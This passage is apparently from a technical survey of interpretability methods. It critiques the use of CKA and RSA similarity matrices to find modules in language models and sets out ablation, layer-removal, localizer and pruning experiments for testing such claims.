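Some researchers compare whole layers instead of clustering neurons or features, and some of them interpret the bright blocks in a layer-by-layer similarity matrix as modules. But each layer contains neurons for many functions, so a block can at best mark a stage of processing that most inputs go through.

### Comparing two layers with CKA

Most of these studies use linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Run the same n inputs through the model and put the hidden states of one layer in the rows of a matrix X, and those of another layer in Y. Centre both sets of vectors. Then

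CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. There is a second way to get the same number, which makes it easier to interpret. XXᵀ and YYᵀ are inputs-by-inputs matrices of dot products, and CKA is the cosine between them when each is flattened into one long list. It is therefore a close relative of RSA.

Like RSA on cosines, CKA doesn't change when a layer's vectors are rotated or all scaled by the same factor. It does change when some directions are stretched more than others, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) notes. Because rotation doesn't affect CKA, two layers can have a high CKA even when a token's vectors in the two layers have a low cosine, as *xKV* (2025) points out for language models. CKA also doesn't identify which features the two layers share.

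CKA can be misleadingly high because it uses dot products, which give more weight to inputs with long vectors, whereas RSA on cosines ignores length. The plain CKA formula also overstates similarity when there are few inputs. For two unrelated sets of n random vectors in p dimensions, it gives about p/(p + n), or 0.89 for 512 inputs and 4,096 dimensions. The error is smaller for real hidden states because they vary mainly along far fewer directions, and a corrected estimator exists.

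### How CRaSh used the blocks

*CRaSh* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) computed CKA between the layers of OPT and LLaMA, two early families of open models from Meta. On a set of science questions, similarity looked nearly uniform across the layers of OPT models below 10 billion parameters, while the 13-billion-parameter model had one block from layer 5 to 20 and another from 25 to 40. On Wikipedia text, blocks appeared from 1.3 billion parameters. *CRaSh* called the size at which blocks appear the "modular point" and suggested that training gradually divides the network into "modules with specific functions or semantics".

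CRaSh uses the similarity between adjacent layers to improve offsite tuning, which lets a customer adapt a company's model without the company sharing the full model or the customer sharing its data. The company sends a shortened copy, the customer trains some of its layers on private data, and the company inserts those layers into the full model. To shorten the copy, CRaSh groups the most similar adjacent layers into clusters, keeps the layer at the centre of each, and reuses the kept layers in place of the missing ones. With OPT-1.3B, the full model then scored 0.5 to 3.8 percentage points higher on eight benchmarks than when the copy contained evenly spaced layers.

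The blocks may have contributed little to this gain. When Zhang and colleagues left out the reuse step and trained evenly spread layers under both methods, clustering did worse than even spacing on five of the eight benchmarks and averaged 0.5 points lower across all eight. Their main results don't include even spacing with reuse, so reuse alone might explain the improvement. They also report that similarity was sometimes an unstable basis for clustering.

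### Similar by construction

Because each layer adds to the hidden state it receives, neighbouring layers would be similar even if the updates were random. Suppose the starting vectors vary equally in every direction, and each layer adds independent noise with a tenth of their variance. With many more inputs than dimensions, the CKA between layer i and a later layer j is about

(10 + i) / (10 + j)

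because the two layers share everything present at layer i and nothing that later layers add. This gives 0.91 for layers 0 and 1, and 0.97 for layers 20 and 21. Ten layers apart, it gives 0.50 for layers 0 and 10 but 0.75 for layers 20 and 30. A network that only adds noise therefore has a bright band along the diagonal that widens with depth, and on a coarse colour scale its late layers could pass for a block.

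*Beyond Adjacent Layers* (Usama and Jung, 2026) reports CKA matrices for 13 more recent models with 1.6 to 14 billion parameters and describes three blocks, with a large one in the middle. It also stresses that among pairs of layers with a CKA of at least 0.8, non-adjacent pairs outnumber adjacent ones by a factor of 3.6 to 15.9. But a model with L layers has (L − 2)/2 times as many non-adjacent pairs as adjacent ones, regardless of their similarity. In Qwen2.5-7B, 26 of 27 adjacent pairs reach the threshold, compared with 125 of 351 non-adjacent ones. In each of the 13 models, at least 91% of adjacent pairs reach it, while the share of non-adjacent pairs ranges from 19 to 100%. Every pair reaches it in Gemma-2-2B, so no blocks are visible in that model at this threshold.

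### One large input can make two layers look alike

A few unusual inputs can also produce a block. Suppose nine texts cover every combination of three levels of sentiment and three levels of formality, each scored −1, 0 or 1. Layer A records only sentiment and layer B only formality. Sentiment and formality are uncorrelated across the nine texts, so the layers' CKA is 0.

Now add a tenth text that is neutral in both respects but has the value M in a second coordinate, in both layers. The other nine texts have 0 there. After centring, this coordinate is 0.9M for the tenth text and −0.1M for the others, so its squares add up to 0.9M². The squares for sentiment add up to 6, as do those for formality. The second coordinate is the only thing the layers have in common, so

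CKA = (0.9M²)² / ((0.9M²)² + 6²)

| Length of the tenth vector (M) | CKA |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.996 |

At M = 10, the layers look almost identical by CKA, although their arrangements of the other nine texts are unrelated. If the tenth text is removed, CKA returns to 0.

*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) found this effect in image classifiers. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) had shown that the layers in a block share a first principal component that explains much of their variance. The 2022 study traced that component to a small group of images with far larger activations than the rest. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random starting values. Excluding the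 most dominant 10% of images removed the block in all three networks tested, and excluding 1% was enough in one of them. Nguyen and colleagues could also prevent the block during training without making the network generalize worse.

In these image networks, blocks appeared as the networks grew wider or deeper relative to their training data. Either dominant inputs or modules could therefore explain CRaSh's modular point. In language models, the massive activations at the first token and some punctuation marks could produce dominant inputs. If every text begins with the same start marker, that token adds the same amount to each text's average, and centring removes it. But a text with one more such token than the others could have the same effect as the tenth text above. No study discussed here tests whether this explains the blocks in LLMs.

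### Removing, repeating and swapping layers

If similar layers do the same work, deleting some of them should do little harm. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped adjacent ones in older models, which kept 72 to 95% of their prediction accuracy. Intervening on the first layer was catastrophic. They used this and other evidence to propose four stages with fuzzy boundaries: combining tokens into words and names, building features, turning these into predictions, and sharpening the result. They suspect that models tolerate deletion because information can bypass any one layer through the running sum. If so, tolerance is weak evidence of what the layer does.

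*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) tested more directly whether CKA identifies redundant layers. It compared CKA with alternatives, including one that swaps two layers and measures how much the model's predictions change. Garcia then removed the layers each method selected in Qwen3-8B, without retraining the model. The table shows the increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

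| Layers removed | Chosen by CKA | Chosen by swapping | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 2.5% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 24.3% | 10.2% | 17.2% |

CKA did worse than the random choice, although each row had only one random choice. Neighbouring layers could also differ greatly in importance. Removing layer 7 raised perplexity by 9.6%, while removing layer 6 raised it by 73.9%.

Usama and Jung had more success using similarity to choose which layers to remove. They clustered layers by cosine similarity or CKA, kept one layer per cluster to halve each model's depth, and retrained briefly. In 12 of 13 models, this gave lower perplexity than dropping the layers that change the hidden state least. Yet the layers in a cluster were not interchangeable. In Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the layer in each cluster that changed its input most gave a perplexity of 35, while keeping the one most similar to the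 rest of its cluster gave 450.

*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* provides the closest match between a similarity matrix and an intervention. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) compared the layers of Qwen3-8B by the next-word predictions that each implies, instead of by CKA, and found boundaries near layers 6 and 25. They then skipped or repeated every run of consecutive layers while the model answered exam questions. Altering runs that crossed layer 6 destroyed accuracy, while skipping layers after 25 did little harm. Repeating layers 18 to 22 improved accuracy.

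However, any run that crosses layer 6 also disrupts layer 6, which Garcia found matters a lot on its own. A single indispensable layer could therefore produce the same result as a boundary between two stages. Layer 6 might be the layer that adds the massive activations, which would also change the similarities sharply there. To measure how much depends on layer 6 alone, one could skip runs of layers that end just before it or start just after it, and compare the results with those from skipping runs of the same length that include it.

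Repeating layers also helps only under specific conditions. When Westerhoff and colleagues used one fixed pattern of skipped and repeated layers for each difficulty level of a mathematics test, Qwen3-8B did about as well as it did with its layers unchanged. *CircuitProbe* (2026) reports that when repeating a run of layers helps, shifting that run by one layer removes the gain or does harm, even though the shifted run contains mostly the same layers. CKA changes too gradually between neighbouring layers to predict exactly where a helpful run starts and ends.

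Researchers build repeated structure into some models. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 1.7 billion parameters whose training copied or reused groups of four layers. The relative contribution of attention rose and fell in a four-layer cycle. Repeated computation can thus leave a periodic pattern, which a search for only one large bright square would miss.

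### A span of layers that carries mathematical skill

Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, used CKA to look for layers that change together when a model learns to reason. They compared six base models with versions trained for reasoning. For each model, they computed CKA between 11 points in every layer and reduced the matrix to one coordinate per point, much as spectral clustering does. They then selected the consecutive layers whose coordinates had changed most, which made up 15 to 35% of the network.

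To test these spans, they copied the reasoning model's weights from those layers into a third version of the same model, trained to follow instructions. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points on the 87 mathematics problems used to find the spans, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two sets of competition problems. Copying the same number of layers from outside the span lowered accuracy on average. On 413 further problems, copying the spans improved five of the six models.

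This is better evidence of a localized function than a bright block, because the controls moved the same number of layers. The effect was partly specific to mathematics, since accuracy on factual questions changed by −5.0 to +2.8 points. But the location depended on the inputs. Spans found with the competition problems mostly fell elsewhere and worked less well, even on those problems. A successful transfer also doesn't show that the reasoning model needs only this span for mathematics.

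Lee and colleagues followed OLMo 3 7B through training and found that similarity within the useful span rose early and then fell below its starting level, so the span was not a block of increasingly similar layers either. In the six main models, they also tried placing the copied layers where the CKA profiles had changed most. This gave lower accuracy than the original method in all 18 comparisons.

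### Telling a stage from an artefact

*A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer* (2026), a study of vision models, calls an observed group of similar layers a "block" and the step of computation it may reflect a "phase". Several checks help determine whether a block reflects a phase.

| Check | If the block is an artefact | If it reflects a stage |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the inputs with the longest vectors, or scale all vectors to length 1 | The block fades or disappears | The block remains |
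| Replace each layer's updates with random ones of the same size | The random version looks much the same | Only the real model has sharp edges |
| Recompute the matrix with other kinds of text | The edges move | The edges stay in place |
| Swap neighbouring layers within the block and across its edge | Both do similar damage | Swaps across the edge do more damage |

Sharp edges are easier to judge from a number than from a colour plot. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) computes the distance between the CKA matrix rows of neighbouring layers. A peak in this distance marks a place where similarity to the rest of the network changes abruptly. In the noise example above, the distance changes smoothly with depth.

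A stricter test is to rebuild the model. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) proposes replacing a vision model's layers with a few blocks that each run several times. The new model has to reproduce the original's intermediate states as well as its final output. If one repeated block can reproduce the states of many consecutive layers, those layers perform nearly the same operation.

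## Testing a proposed module by intervention

Similarity matrices and clusters can suggest which units to test, but they can't replace an intervention. Two networks can compute the same function with very different hidden states, and networks with nearly identical similarity matrices can rely on different information. Both are easiest to see in small networks.

### One function, many matrices

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse networks with two layers of weights and no non-linear function. The weights W₁ turn an input x into a hidden state h, and the weights W₂ turn h into the output. For any invertible matrix Q,

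(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for every input. But the hidden states become Qh, and their dot products become hᵢᵀ(QᵀQ)hⱼ, which generally differ from the original ones unless Q is a rotation or reflection.

Suppose that a network has to report whether an item is an animal or a vehicle, and whether it is large or small. Its hidden state has one coordinate for category (1 for animals, −1 for vehicles) and one for size (1 for large, −1 for small), and W₂ copies both to the output. We can double either coordinate in the hidden state and halve its weight in W₂:

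| Hidden state | Horse–cat | Horse–bus | Horse–bike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Category doubled | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1 |
| Size doubled | −0.6 | 0.6 | −1 |

Doubling the category coordinate produces blocks for animals and vehicles, and doubling the size coordinate produces blocks for large and small items. All three networks give the same answers.

Rotating the hidden states preserves the similarity matrix but changes what each unit does. In the original network, setting the category unit to zero destroys the answers about category but leaves those about size intact. If we rotate the hidden states by 45 degrees and adjust W₂ to match, each unit depends equally on category and size. Setting one unit to zero then leaves both answers correct for two of the items and undecided for the other two. The two networks have the same function and the same similarity matrix, but only the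 original has a separate unit for each task.

Similar hidden states don't determine the function either. A network that reports only size could have exactly the same hidden layer as one that reports both properties, but different weights in W₂.

Trained networks nevertheless often have matrices that reflect their task, and Braun and colleagues offer an explanation. Noise in the inputs affects the output only through the product W₂W₁, so resisting it doesn't require any particular hidden layer. Low error on new data doesn't require one either. But with noise in the weights, scaled suitably, the expected error grows with

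‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where the columns of X are the inputs. For the four items in the example, this sum is 10 in the original network and 21.25 when either coordinate is doubled. The minimum, 8, has both coordinates equally large, as in the original. In general, all the networks that minimize this sum for a given task have the same similarity matrix. If training favours such networks, for example by penalizing large weights, the matrix can reveal something about the task. Rotation is still possible, though, so this supports conclusions about how inputs are grouped much more than conclusions about modules.

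The proofs cover only two-layer linear networks, but Braun and colleagues also experimented on a non-linear network they had trained to recognise handwritten digits. They changed its hidden activations on 1,024 images until a plot of the activations looked like two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. Adding neurons with no outgoing connections also changes the similarity matrix but not the output. Such neurons could form a clean cluster in a search for modules, but ablating them would show that they don't affect the output.

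### A simple feature can dominate the matrix

One feature can be far more visible than another in a network's hidden states, even when the network uses both equally. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on lists of 32 binary inputs. Each network had to output an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard one, whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. It learned to output both perfectly on new data.

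Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Representation biases* that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one for only about 5%. The top two principal components separated the inputs by the easy feature but barely reflected the hard one.

The gap is even larger in a similarity matrix. Suppose that the two features account for exactly 50% and 5% of the variance, and that the other 45% is independent noise. If all the centred vectors have about the same length, the expected cosines are:

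| | Same hard feature | Different hard feature |
|---|---|---|
| Same easy feature | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Different easy feature | −0.45 | −0.55 |

The easy feature shifts the cosine by 1 and the hard feature by 0.1. Because variance grows with the square of the shift, the easy feature explains 100 times as much of the variance among the cosines, but only ten times as much of the variance in the hidden states. A researcher could easily conclude that the network does not use the hard feature, although half of the network's output depends on it.

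Part of the gap in variance between easy and hard features comes from the order of learning. Networks learn easy features sooner, and those they learn first tend to take up more variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. Another reason for the gap is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, which produce different intermediate signals. For example, it can detect that exactly one of two inputs is 1 by checking for "at least one, but not both" or for "only the first, or only the second". The gap disappeared when the researchers also counted all the variance related to the hard feature's four inputs.

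The bias also distorts comparisons between networks. In the 2025 paper, a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained on the same set of hard tasks sometimes looked less like each other than like networks that computed easier functions of the same inputs. Networks that perform the same tasks can therefore have different hidden states.

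The bias toward easy features can also affect searches for modules. Most units in these networks responded to the easy feature, and even units that carried information about the hard one tended to carry more about the easy one. Lampinen and colleagues point out that clustering could group these units with those that encode only the easy feature. Researchers would then never identify a module for the hard feature as a candidate for ablation.

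The 2024 study found similar biases in transformers, which tended to represent features more strongly if they came earlier in the output. But the effects depended on the architecture, training method and task, and could reverse, so we can't correct for them by assuming that every complex feature is underrepresented by the same factor.

### Different features with the same matrix

Networks that use different features can also produce similar matrices. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes one system that encodes how objects reflect light and another that encodes their shape. Balloons and light bulbs are similar in both respects, while dogs and light bulbs differ in both. With enough such objects, the two systems' matrices would be highly correlated even though the systems encode different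 properties.

To test this, the researchers trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs from ten categories and measured how far apart the categories were in its hidden states. They then added one pixel to every photograph, whose position identified the photograph's category. They placed the pixels close together for categories that were close together in the first network. A second network, trained on these altered photographs, learned to rely entirely on the pixel. It classified new photographs perfectly when they contained the pixel and at about chance level when they didn't.

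On photographs with the pixel, the RSA correlation between the two networks was nearly as high as between two ordinary networks. It was low on photographs without the pixel, and also much lower for networks whose pixel positions didn't match the distances between the categories. The high correlation therefore came from the arrangement of the pixels, not from any shared way of recognising objects.

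Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. They placed a small patch on each image so that the positions matched the monkeys' similarity matrix. A network that relied only on the patch matched the recordings as well as a network trained on ordinary images did.

The pixels and patches were designed to produce this result, and natural confounds will rarely match so closely. But the researchers argue that a partial match is likely because natural categories are hierarchical. Dogs and cats resemble each other in colour and texture as well as shape, and both differ from ships in all three. A partial match is also likely in text when vocabulary varies with the kind of reasoning, as it does in Han and colleagues' tasks.

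Two similarity matrices may match only because the vocabulary of the inputs varies with the kind of reasoning. Researchers can test this by using the same vocabulary for every kind of reasoning. If the match disappears, vocabulary probably produced it.

### Limited claims that survive

Similarity matrices can still be useful. Lampinen and colleagues stress that the easy feature plays a causal role in their networks. The network trained on both features looks like the one trained on the easy feature because they share a computation. A matrix can thus be correct but incomplete, and it is a mistake to assume that it shows everything the network computes.

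Not all users of RSA claim to have found a shared mechanism. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers use "similar representations" as shorthand for similar patterns of distances. A matrix can directly support that claim, which is about how a set of inputs is arranged. Schütt and colleagues developed a bootstrap that resamples both participants and stimuli, so that such a claim can extend to new ones. This doesn't remove confounds, because new stimuli of the same kind will usually have the same confounds.

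Even the critics don't recommend abandoning RSA. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024) call for more RSA studies that manipulate images in ways motivated by theory. Crossed designs apply this kind of manipulation to text.

Schiekiera and colleagues found that LLMs' choices of related nouns helped predict their hidden-state similarities for nouns held out of the analysis. This is evidence that the arrangement of hidden states in real LLMs is related to their behaviour, so the freedom in the mathematics doesn't mean that the matrices of trained models are arbitrary. But this correlation doesn't show which units produced the choices either.

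### Designing the intervention

Suppose a cluster of neurons appears to form a module for arithmetic. A good test is to select the neurons using one set of tasks, such as addition in digits, then ablate them and measure how much accuracy drops on other tasks, such as multiplication and word problems. Measuring accuracy only on the sums used to select the neurons is a weaker test. It is nearly circular, because any method that picks the most important neurons for some questions should find neurons that matter for those questions. If ablation reduces accuracy only on the original sums, the neurons may belong to a narrow procedure or a particular prompt format instead of a module for arithmetic.

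The damage also needs a baseline, usually the damage from removing the same number of random neurons. Drawing these neurons from the whole model can make the baseline too low. Garcia found that removing one layer of Qwen3-8B harmed the model far more than removing its neighbour, so removing neurons could do a lot of damage simply because they are in an important layer. In the study by Han and colleagues, only the language neurons had a substantial presence in the early layers, so their control should include the same proportion of early-layer neurons.

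The effect of setting a neuron to zero also depends on its activity. The change is small if the neuron's value is usually near zero, and may be large if the value is usually large. For each selected neuron, one can therefore draw a control neuron from the same layer with a similar average and spread of activation. Repeating this many times shows how much the damage varies between control sets. If the selected set does more damage than all N control sets, the p-value for that model is 1/(N + 1), which is 0.25 with three control sets and 0.01 with 99.

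Even a large and selective drop can be misleading if one task is more fragile than another. Suppose that a model prefers the correct answer by a margin of 2 on sums and by 8 on grammar questions. Any damage that lowers both margins by 3 makes the sums fail and leaves the grammar intact, although it affects both equally. To rule this out, researchers look for a double dissociation, in which removing set A harms only one family of tasks and removing set B harms only the other. The accuracies might look like this (the numbers are invented):

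| Neurons removed | Arithmetic | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Set A | 50% | 88% |
| Set B | 87% | 55% |
| Matched control sets, average | 88% | 88% |

Greater fragility could explain the row for set A, but it couldn't also explain the row for set B. Reporting the margins along with the accuracies helps, because the margins show damage too small to change an answer.

The result shouldn't depend on one choice of set size, because removing very few neurons may leave the module working and removing too many harms performance on all tasks. One should remove neurons in steps, such as 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%, and plot the accuracy on both families of tasks. To compare two proposed modules fairly, one can find how many neurons must be removed from each to halve the margin on its target tasks, and check how much performance on the other tasks has dropped at that point. If it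 drops almost as fast as performance on the target tasks, the neurons are at most somewhat specialized.

Other units may also compensate for the ones removed. If sets A and C can each supply the answer, removing either might lower accuracy by 1 percentage point, while removing both lowers it by 40. A plausible module that seems to do nothing is therefore worth ablating together with the next most important neurons. Another approach is to keep the proposed module intact and disrupt everything else, as Hanna and colleagues do to measure a circuit's faithfulness. If the model still performs the task, the module is sufficient for it on those inputs, even if the model can also perform the task without the module.

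Lampinen and colleagues warn that inserting a strong signal for one feature can overwhelm the contribution of others, so that one of several mechanisms looks like the only one. This may also be a concern for concept vectors, because Opiełka and colleagues could steer answers with attention heads that the model didn't appear to rely on normally.

Interventions test only the units that researchers select. If they select units by variance or co-activation, a successful ablation confirms that those units matter but doesn't show that no others do. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible and looking for behaviour that the known features don't explain.

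### The language network

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, adapted the localizer, a test that neuroscientists use to find the language areas of a person's brain. It compares activity during a target condition with activity during a similar control condition. The researchers gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. They then ranked the units by how much more active they were for the sentences than for the non-words.

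The localizer's units are coordinates of the hidden state after each layer, not neurons. A model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers has 131,072 units, so the top 1% contains about 1,311. Unlike attribution patching, the localizer selects units by their activity alone.

The selected units responded in the same way to new stimuli. They were more active for sentences than for any other stimuli, including equations, computer code and random characters. Randomly chosen units didn't show this pattern.

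The researchers then ablated the units in ten models with up to 13 billion parameters and tested the models on three language benchmarks. Removing 0.125% of the units lowered performance by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. With 1% removed, the models couldn't continue "The quick brown fox". Mistral-7B repeated "fool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when random units were removed instead.

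This is strong evidence that the selected units matter for language, and the researchers tested them on tasks that played no part in selecting them. The control is weaker because it used only three random sets per model, drawn from all the remaining units without matching for layer or activity. If the localizer picked the few coordinates with extremely large values and the random sets mostly missed them, some of the damage could come from disturbing the model's normal range of values rather than from removing units that process language.

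The result also doesn't show that language is separate from other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues say that without these units a model can't understand its input, and so can't perform any task presented in words. Removing them should therefore harm arithmetic word problems as well as grammar, so these tasks can't show a double dissociation. In contrast, ablating the language neurons that Han and colleagues identified barely affected the other domains.

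The difference may come from how the studies selected their units. Comparing sentences with non-words can pick out anything involved in reading meaningful text, while comparing "The actresses" with "The actress" isolates what the model needs to choose a verb form. The studies also removed different kinds and numbers of units from different models, so it is unclear which difference matters. Applying both selection methods to the same model and running the same tasks after each ablation would help show whether the selection method explains the results.

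### Mixed results for reasoning

AlKhamissi and colleagues also adapted localizers for two other brain networks. For demanding reasoning, they compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. For social reasoning, they compared ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs, maps or signs. Both kinds of story require keeping track of something that no longer matches reality, but only the false-belief stories involve a person's beliefs.

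Researchers removed the top 1% of units in ten instruction-tuned models and tested them on 4,914 mathematics questions and 620 short stories about beliefs. Removing the reasoning units hurt performance more than removing random units in only three models, with larger drops on harder questions. Removing the social units had a comparable effect in four models. The p-values for these subsets were low, but they are hard to interpret because the models were selected using the same results. Testing all ten models on new questions would show whether the same ones still show these effects.

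A larger follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), had less encouraging results. The researchers tested 11 language models and five models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They set the selected 1% of units to zero and compared the damage with the damage from zeroing 15 random sets of units and from zeroing the units that the localizer ranked lowest.

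Across six benchmarks, intervening on the selected units didn't lower performance significantly more than intervening on the controls. On the main set of mathematics questions, intervening on the lowest-ranked units lowered performance significantly more than intervening on the selected ones. Intervening on units from the arithmetic localizer also lowered performance on all three social reasoning tests more than intervening on units from the social localizer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the modules were separate.

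Jamaa and colleagues suggest that the localizers cover too little of each ability, since the arithmetic one contains only addition and subtraction. They also note that the relevant computations may happen inside the layers, where measuring layer outputs can miss them. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against this selection method than against the existence of modules.

The study may also have used too few stories. With ten stories in each condition, chance would put about 1% of units more than 2.5 standard errors above zero, as many as the study selected. If only a few units truly respond to beliefs, most of the selected set could be noise. The language localizer has 24 times as many items per condition, so a real difference of the same size is about five times as large relative to its standard error. Selecting units separately on each half of a larger collection of stories would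 show how many selections are stable. If the two sets of units barely overlapped, there would be little point in ablating either.

### Removing a capability by pruning

Pruning means permanently removing parts of a network. Engineers usually do it to make a model smaller, but it can also target one capability. In *Dissecting Language Models* (2024), Pochinkov and Schoots used it for machine unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model lose a particular ability or piece of knowledge. They scored each neuron by its importance for the targeted capability relative to its importance for the model's other work:

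score = importance for the target / importance for everything else

A neuron with an importance of 4 for code and 1 for other text has a ratio of 4, so pruning removes it early. A neuron with an importance of 8 for both has a ratio of 1 and stays, although it matters more for code than the first neuron does. Using this ratio avoids removing neurons that are important for nearly everything. The study found specialized neurons, meaning neurons that mattered more for particular tasks, in both the feed-forward and attention parts of the models.

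Pruning can disable a capability even if it has no module with clear boundaries, as long as the capability depends on certain neurons more than other tasks do. A neuron that looks unimportant on the retained text may also be essential for a task missing from that text. And a model can fail at a task while still having some of what it needs to do it. A stricter test of removal would use new prompts and a short period of retraining. If the ability returns much faster than an untrained model could learn it, pruning probably disrupted access to it without removing it.

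Later work suggests that some parts of language are easier to target than broad kinds of reasoning. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) removed neurons in Llama-3 that were linked to particular parts of speech, which changed the part-of-speech tags for 59.2% of adjectives, 46.3% of verbs, 37% of adverbs and 22.3% of nouns. Removing random neurons changed fewer than 5% of tags in every category.

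The selected neurons clearly matter more than random ones. But showing that the four categories are separable would also require measuring how removing verb neurons affects nouns, and likewise for every other pair of categories. If removing verb neurons also changed 40% of the nouns, those neurons would be important for grammar in general rather than specifically for verbs.

Han and colleagues provide the most complete test of this kind for broader abilities, because they measured how each task's neurons affect every other task. The pattern was fairly consistent across their six models, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.59 between pairs of models. They also note that a 2026 study by AlKhamissi and colleagues found neurons that respond to different forms of reasoning but didn't test whether these groups of neurons overlap or whether the models depend on them.

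Social reasoning remains the least certain case. The localizers failed to isolate it reliably, and in the study by Han and colleagues, removing its neurons did less damage within the domain than in any of the other three. A more direct test than another similarity matrix would be to select social neurons by attribution patching on one group of belief tasks, then ablate them and measure performance on different belief tasks and on physical tasks of equal difficulty.
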